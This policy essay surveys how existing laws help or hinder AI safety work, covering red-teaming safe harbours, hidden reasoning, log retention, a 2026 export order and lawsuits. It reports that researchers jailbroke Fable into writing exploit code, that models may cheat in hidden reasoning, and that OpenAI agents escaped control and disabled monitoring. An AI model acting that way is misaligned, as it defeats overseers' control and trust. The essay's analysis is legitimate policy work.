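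In November 2025, the British government proposed letting ministers authorise particular organisations to run these tests. A minister told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" under existing law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The proposal became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on April 29, 2026.

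An earlier version of the bill covered only tools for making child abuse images. As Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained, the government widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children. The scheme has several safeguards:

- Ministers must first set out the defence in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve.
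- They then authorise individual testers. They can attach conditions, charge fees to cover costs, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
- The regulations can make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions.
- Experts in AI and child safety help design rules to stop images from leaking and to protect the researchers who have to look at them.

Ministers have had the power to make these regulations since June 29, 2026, but they do not appear to have used it yet, and testers have no new defence until they do. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says the government left the details to regulations so that it could change them as the technology develops.

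The Act also makes it an offence to possess or supply an AI tool made to generate child abuse images, though this offence was not yet in force in late August. Someone charged can argue that they acted to prevent or investigate crime, but they have to prove it in court. Advance authorisation would be much safer for a company than relying on that defence.

Even once the scheme starts, testing will be voluntary, and ministers plan to authorise only a small number of organisations to do it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025) reports that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. AISI also concedes that testing before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models that offenders adapt on their own computers.

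### The same problem in the United States

US federal law has no general exception for testing either. It gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three abuse images and promptly destroys or reports them, but not to someone who produces them. A tester can't know in advance whether a model will produce images of wholly invented children, which the Constitution protects unless they are obscene, or images of identifiable real children, which it generally does not protect.

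Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, wrote in 2024 that prosecutors and courts must respect these distinctions but that online platforms probably won't. The law requires platforms to report abuse images they find, and she expected them to report every kind and leave the authorities to tell them apart.

Researchers have checked training data for abuse images without looking at the pictures themselves. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford examined LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of captioned pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. He compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images and had child-protection experts in Canada confirm matches. He found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a cleaned version. But fingerprints can identify only pictures that someone has already catalogued, so this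 method can't test what new images a model will create.

Stanford researchers have asked Congress to let companies test their models without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* records that Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings on such a safe harbour in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. No such law appears to have passed.

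Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports her proposal but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model safer. This is a fair objection to blaming the law for every failure, because a company can block many harmful requests without testing for illegal images, and a safe harbour only helps companies that want to test.

### Three legal risks for outside testers

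Most safety tests don't produce illegal content, but an outsider who runs them may still break a company's rules.

| Rule | What it forbids | How it could affect a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software | A company could treat getting past a model's safeguards as breaking a lock |
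| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Accessing a computer without authorisation | A company could argue that a banned user who returns has no authorisation |
| Terms of service | Whatever the company chooses, often including attempts to obtain harmful outputs | The company can close the account or sue for breach of contract |

The anti-hacking law is less threatening to researchers than it used to be. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to access information do not break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The following year, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers. But companies can still sue, and the policy was written for research into security flaws, so it may not cover a researcher who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous advice.

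Companies have used their terms against people who test for copyright infringement. Around the end of 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned his account and then others he opened to continue. In early 2024 OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT, because the newspaper had used prompts that OpenAI called deceptive to make it reproduce articles. Most independent researchers, unlike the newspaper, cannot afford lawyers.

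### The safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains how terms of service can hinder safety testing. Companies' usage policies prohibit inputs that elicit certain undesirable outputs, including many that are legal. Violating a usage policy also violates the terms of service, so a researcher who elicits these outputs for a safety test can lose access or face legal action.

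The paper proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts for such testing. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, so that a company would not decide who could test its models. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

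An attacker could exploit the proposal by claiming to be a researcher. Vetting and disclosure rules reduce this risk, but they also bring back some of the delay and exclusion the proposal was meant to remove.

### The Copyright Office's refusal

On the Copyright Office's advice, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years. Researchers asked for an exemption to bypass locks on generative AI systems so they could study bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting such research.

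In October 2024 the Librarian refused the exemption. The Copyright Office had accepted that the research was valuable but found too little evidence that section 1201 was holding it back. Researchers were mainly worried about losing their accounts, and an exemption from copyright law could not stop companies from closing them. The Office also thought that common techniques, such as writing prompts that get round a model's safeguards, did not appear to break section 1201.

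That reasoning is persuasive for research done by typing prompts into a chatbot. It makes section 1201 a smaller obstacle than researchers had feared, and terms of service a larger one. But the Office's view does not bind the courts, and a cautious university lawyer may still prefer an explicit exemption. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

Protection since then has come mostly from voluntary promises. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice commit not to sue the independent evaluators they give access to their most advanced models. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that companies can adopt. Neither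 measure protects researchers who test the systems of a company that has made no such promise.

### Did lawsuits make developers secretive about data?

Outsiders can test a model more reliably if they know what it was trained on. They can check, for instance, whether the training data included the test questions or whether the developer removed information about dangerous biology. Developers have become less willing to disclose their training data, and people often blame copyright lawsuits.

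The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing, models and users. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. Lawsuits were multiplying throughout this period, so they can't easily explain both the rise and the fall. The scores are also hard to compare because in 2024 companies could submit information they had not published before, and in 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions and some of the companies. Training data was among the lowest-scoring areas in all three years.

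The documents that accompany individual models are better evidence.

| Model | Date | What its developer disclosed about training data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | May 2020 | Five sources and their sizes, though two were vaguely described book collections |
| Meta's first Llama | February 2023 | Seven sources and their shares, including Books3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | Public and licensed data, with no list of sources |
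| Meta's Llama 2 | July 2023 | A new mix of publicly available online data |

OpenAI said it withheld details about GPT-4 because of competition and safety. Programmers had already sued over Copilot and artists over image generators, but authors did not begin suing OpenAI over books until June 2023, after GPT-4's release. Competition is therefore plausibly OpenAI's main reason.

The evidence about Meta points more clearly to copyright. When Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in July 2023, their complaint relied on the company's own disclosure that it had used Books3. Later filings included an internal Meta email proposing that the company not disclose its use of LibGen, a library of pirated books, to train a newer model.

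DeepSeek, which the main American lawsuits have not targeted, is a rough comparison. It published V3's engineering in unusual detail but did not list the sources of the model's training text either. A developer with little fear of lawsuits from American authors can evidently still have enough commercial reason to keep its data secret. Lawsuits probably strengthened the secrecy that competition had already started, and they had the most effect on companies that had used pirated books.

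### What lawsuits and regulators have forced into the open

Lawsuits also reveal information that companies keep secret. Without *Bartz*, the public would probably not know about Anthropic's pirated library or its book scanning. The settlement produced a searchable list of the works it covers. But most of what lawyers see in such cases stays confidential. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on secured computers, but safety researchers got no access.

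Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, whether or not anyone sues. A template from July 2025 calls for the names of large public datasets, a description of the companies' use of licensed, personal and synthetic data, and a list of the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content collected. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is less. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on sale in August 2025.

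The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, including copyright, and it is more useful for that than for safety. A publisher can use it to find out whether a developer crawled its site. It can also tell a safety researcher that a model was trained on a scientific archive, but not whether the developer removed the papers on dangerous viruses.

A draft bill by US Senator Marsha Blackburn would go further for copyright owners. It would let creators who suspect that a developer used their work ask a court for a subpoena to make the developer disclose its training data, MeriTalk reports. The disclosed data would be useful evidence for a lawsuit, but a developer that expected subpoenas might keep fewer records unless the law required it to keep them.

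### Hidden reasoning

Developers also hide some of what their models write. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, users saw a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the full text. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason, since a rival could train its own model on the full reasoning. OpenAI warned some users who tried to extract the full text that they could lose access. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries in May 2025, and developers complained that they could no longer see why their software had gone wrong.

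Contracts do little to stop people in other countries from copying a model's outputs, as the disputes over Chinese distillation show, so companies have turned to secrecy. This makes independent testing harder. For example, a model may decide in its reasoning to cheat on a task and then present the result as honest work. An evaluator who reads the full reasoning can catch this, but a summary may leave it out.

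OpenAI also gave a safety reason for hiding the reasoning. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of deception, and it feared that training the model to make its reasoning presentable would also teach it to hide those signs. If the public can't see the reasoning, OpenAI is under less pressure to train the model that way. This is a reason to hide reasoning from ordinary users, but not from trusted evaluators, who can read it under a confidentiality agreement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received access to reasoning from GPT-5 on such terms in 2025. Under this arrangement, the company still decides which evaluators to trust.

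### How long should a company keep conversations?

Investigators who want to know what a model did, or who misused it, need records. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires. It sets no fixed time limit and lets companies keep records for security, but a company that keeps everything indefinitely will struggle to justify doing so.

Suppose an attacker uses a chatbot for 90 days to plan a series of break-ins, and the police identify the account on day 100. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, only those from about the last 20 days of planning remain, and the records of how the attack began are gone.

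Companies try to resolve this conflict by keeping suspicious conversations longer. Under a policy Anthropic announced in 2025, it deletes most consumer conversations within 30 days of the user deleting them, but it can keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, and the scores those systems assign for up to seven years. This works only if the systems flag misuse in time, so the record of a new kind of attack that they miss can be deleted before anyone knows to look for it.

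Other laws require companies to keep records. Since 2024, US companies that report child abuse material have had to preserve it for a year, up from 90 days. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. This exception leaves companies and regulators to settle the conflict with privacy law.

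### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case led to the largest known exception to an AI company's deletion rules. *The New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over its models' training and outputs, argued that users who had obtained articles through ChatGPT might delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

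OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order now required it to keep them indefinitely, even when users had asked for deletion or privacy law would have required it. The order did not affect ChatGPT's business and education versions or customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

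The duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

The order did little for safety, although it preserved the kind of record an investigator might want. OpenAI stored the logs separately and let only a small legal and security team use them, for the purposes of the case. The order showed that a court can override deletion on a huge scale when it considers evidence important enough. It also gave privacy-conscious users a reason to move to services that keep no logs, where nobody can investigate misuse afterwards.

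### Monitoring without reading every conversation

Developers can learn something about misuse without having people read individual chats. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024:

- Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
- The system turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together.
- Claude gives each group a title and description, again without private details.
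- The system drops groups with too few conversations or users, and analysts see only those that remain.

Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy in a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew. It has also found misuse that no single conversation revealed, such as many accounts using similar prompts to write spam meant to manipulate search engines.

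The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare misuse. If a group appears only once it has 1,000 conversations, 20 people asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous will not show up. Lowering the threshold would reveal them but would also make it easier to identify people who had done nothing wrong. To act against the spammers, Anthropic's safety staff had to relax the privacy protection and link the group back to particular accounts. This monitoring can therefore show a company where to look even if it deletes most conversations quickly, but the company can't use it to reconstruct an incident after the records have been deleted.

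## Can such laws be used for safety on purpose?

Governments and campaigners have begun to use laws written for other purposes to make AI safer. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two of the strongest AI models offline within hours, but their developer restored them after adding a filter against one technique. Lawsuits with a similar aim are recent, and none seems to have produced a court order yet. Amending laws that obstruct safety work may achieve more than applying laws beyond their original purpose to obstruct AI development.

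Four questions help to compare these tools: whether the tool affects what makes a model dangerous, what developers will switch to in response, whether anyone can adjust the tool, and whether it is legitimate to use a law for a purpose it does not state.

### Using copyright to slow AI down

In late 2022, people worried about AI risk were debating online whether copyright law could slow AI down. The argument was that if a court required licences for training data, developers would have less of it, their models would be less capable, and safety researchers would gain time. Supporters could pay artists' legal costs, much as the investor Peter Thiel had funded the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker.

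A broader plan from 2023 proposed funding lawsuits by artists and writers, especially in Europe, where its proponent thought the case against unlicensed scraping was stronger. The main argument was that existing laws can be enforced now, while a new AI law takes at least a year or two, and that companies can lobby to weaken a new law but can only try not to lose a lawsuit. The plan followed the example of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that fought coal plants one at a time over any violations it could find. A supporter added that a group worried about carbon emissions can sensibly help residents who oppose a plant only to save their view, because the plant may never open if they win.

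That comparison fails if the plaintiffs will accept money. Unlike the loss of a view, an author's complaint can often be resolved with a fee. In *Bartz*, for example, the authors settled for money and Anthropic did not have to withdraw a model.

Critics also objected that such laws are poorly aimed at catastrophic risk. Copyright law deals with whose work a model learned from and doesn't address what the model can do. One critic similarly argued, about environmental law, that an AI system that runs on geothermal power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. Lawsuits usually follow harm, so they are a poor defence against a system that becomes dangerous suddenly, perhaps before its release.

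Supporters can reply that any delay gives more time for safety work, whatever its cause, but the delay may be short. Respecting opt-outs removed 8 percent of the English training text for Apertus. Training sets grew about 26-fold in the two years between the first Llama and Qwen3. At that pace, losing 8 percent of the text would set a developer back by less than three weeks, and losing half would set it back by about five months. These estimates are rough because some text is much harder to replace than the rest.

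Developers can also switch to other methods. In the 2022 debate, one participant worried that a shortage of text would lead developers to favour reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The participant thought that systems trained mainly this way were more dangerous than models that only predict text. Developers have since combined reinforcement learning with text prediction for reasons unrelated to copyright, so a licensing rule would now add little to that trend.

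The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes expanding copyright. It argues that a win for rights holders could leave AI under the control of wealthy companies and weaken fair use for researchers, without protecting artists' jobs from automation. Safety campaigners might welcome having fewer developers because regulators could monitor them more easily, but those left would be the richest companies, which build the most capable models. EFF also thought an appeals court was unlikely to uphold the ruling against ROSS, but the Third Circuit upheld it.

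Developers in other countries may escape a national licensing rule. A failed lawsuit can also leave developers in a stronger position than before. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both produced rulings that training was fair use, and American developers had no such rulings until authors sued them. Other critics feared that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic employees inside AI companies. The plan's proponent answered that years of good relations with those companies had not slowed their work.

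### The June 2026 export order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, who used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

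On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal basis. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

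It is doubtful whether answering a prompt counts as such a release. A user of Fable never sees its weights, and Commerce had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

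In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless found the government's authority plausible. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which they had not traditionally covered. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, but Commerce lifted it a week later.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable can still find the same vulnerabilities, and that a filter tuned to one technique does nothing against undiscovered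 ones.

Anthropic reports that the ability was not unique to Fable. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a much more serious problem. He said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have switched to another model on the day of the order.

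The order was easy to adjust. Tech Policy Press reports that on June 26 Commerce let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments.

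The order also hurt people it was not aimed at. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it cut off foreign partners who were using the models to defend computer networks. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower order covering only the weights could have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the safeguards.

Some of the effects on oversight may outlast the filter. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed scale has four criteria:

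- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these, because weaker models could do the same thing. With a published threshold on such a scale, the government and the company could have used the same standard to decide whether to withdraw Fable.

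Keeping a hacking tool from hostile governments is close to the normal purpose of export controls, so the strongest objections concern procedure. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter the preclearance system that the order had disclaimed. The progressive Center for American Progress also called the result "de facto licensing". An analyst quoted by Gizmodo said that export rules "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that Congress should write laws for dangerous models.

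Secrecy made the order harder to defend. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observed that outsiders did not know why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. It added that without wider safety rules, Commerce may have no option but private, one-off orders. Some European lawmakers called the US power a "kill switch", and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that such interventions give other countries a strong reason to build their own models, which Commerce could not withdraw.

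### The nonprofits' suit in California

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers harm to rights that a whole community shares, such as the right to clean air. Both are broad enough to apply to new products. Several California cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint under nuisance law, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

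On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They asked a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs consider five practices unlawful:

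- having AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and cite a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

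A private plaintiff can sue under this law only after losing money or property. The nonprofits argue that they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI risks. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case has some chance of succeeding.

The suit targets dangerous abilities more directly than a copyright claim does, but a judge would struggle to write the requested order. "Artificial general intelligence" has no agreed test, and most training runs improve a model's useful and dangerous abilities together. The order would also bind only the five companies, so developers such as DeepSeek could continue. No court had ruled by mid-November, and there is no sign that the suit has changed any model.

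### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same two bodies of law. His case concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part over about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

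These allegations are much narrower than the nonprofits'. A judge can decide whether a company's statements were true, and can order it to isolate its tests or report incidents without first defining superintelligence. Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

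The size of the fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted 5 million misled users, the total would be $25 billion. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests is therefore probably more important than the likely fine.

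So far, the timing offers no evidence that the suit prompted OpenAI's new safeguards. OpenAI described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring in a report on August 26, before Bonta announced his investigation in September. The attack itself more likely prompted them. OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that every major developer faces the same problem and that Bonta appeared to be singling it out.

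A company can avoid lawsuits over misleading safety statements by making its systems safer, but also by promising less. Copyright suits appear to have made some developers more secretive about their data, and suits over safety claims could similarly lead companies to withhold incident reports unless a law requires them to publish the reports.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to young users, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's motion may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was also still dealing with the Hugging Face attack. In October eight more states sued and asked courts to stop OpenAI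 from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Given the state of alignment research, such an order could amount to an indefinite ban.

### Location checks in chips

An export licence is hard to enforce when nobody knows where a chip goes after its sale, but a location check could help. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

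Suppose a chip is meant to be in a Malaysian data centre and the server checking its location is in Singapore. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A fast reply therefore rules out China, but a slow one proves little because a busy network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device near the server.

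Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. That December, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. China's internet regulator had summoned the company in July over suspected tracking and shut-off features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features, but the suspicion alone gives Chinese buyers another reason to prefer Huawei.

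Location checks serve the stated purpose of export controls, so using them raises few questions of legitimacy. They contribute to safety indirectly. They show where a chip is, but not what it is computing or who has rented it, so they would not reveal that a Chinese company was training a model in a Malaysian data centre.

Secure hardware could support a rule aimed more directly at AI development. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors could then check whether a developer's account of its training matched what its chips had done. This would help verify an agreement to limit large training runs, if governments ever made one. Inspectors would still learn little about how the resulting model behaves.

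### Letting competitors cooperate on safety

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or delay products, so it can prevent an agreement that would make everyone safer. Suppose two companies both want to spend three more months testing their next models. If either waits alone, it loses customers to the other, so both release early. They could solve this problem by agreeing to wait, but a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to withhold a product.

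Coordinating to slow AI development carries legal risk. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally doing so, possibly to the detriment of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Nine days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace.

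AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep out rivals (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

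Suspicion of a shared delay is reasonable, because the delay would also spare the leading companies the cost of competing. But much safety work doesn't require companies to agree on release dates. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would exempt only the sharing of information about threats.

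Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for joint safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. Anthropic and its partners began work on the common scale for jailbreaks before the bill existed, which supports this view. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, but the letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

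An explicit exemption would still reassure cautious lawyers. Like Britain's plan to authorise testers of child-abuse safeguards, it would remove an obstacle to safety work instead of making AI development more expensive. If it covered only attacks, incidents and test results, companies would have little opportunity to abuse it. An exemption for agreed delays would be riskier, and should at least require government supervision and expire after a fixed period.

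### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Reaches what is dangerous? | Likely substitute | Adjustable? | Fits the law's own aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright suits | Hardly | Payment or other data | Slowly, by later rulings | Poorly, if the goal is to slow AI |
| June export order | Partly, through one filter | Other capable models | Within days | Yes in aim, doubtful in procedure |
| Nonprofits' suit | Yes, if a judge grants it | Developers outside the case | By court order | Disputed |
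| California's suit | Partly: testing and monitoring | Fewer public promises | By court order | Mostly |
| Chip location checks | No, only chips' whereabouts | Rented or Chinese chips | Yes, by changing the rule | Yes |
| Competition exemption | Depends on what companies agree | Cooperation under existing law | Yes, especially if it expires | Yes, if Congress states the aim |

Using a law for an unstated aim can be proper. American prosecutors convicted the gangster Al Capone of tax evasion because they could not prove his other crimes, and few people object, since he had evaded taxes and was sentenced for it. A similar standard for AI would require a real violation and a remedy that fits it.

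Authors whose books a company pirated are entitled to damages under that standard, whatever the motives of the people paying their lawyers. A judge who also ordered the company to delete its models, as American regulators have done with some smaller systems, would need to base that order on the authors' loss, not on a general fear of AI. The June order fits the standard less well because it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries but shut out every foreign national. California's suit fits better if Bonta can prove his claims, because safer testing and accurate reporting would directly correct what he accuses OpenAI of doing.

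Export controls were the quickest tool and had the fewest checks. Commerce could act within days of a report because it did not have to publish its evidence or convince a judge. A court hears both sides, but Bonta filed his suit almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a trial could take years. A licensing law with published standards and a quick appeal could combine some of the speed of the June order with some of the fairness of a trial. Days before Commerce used export controls against his company, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.
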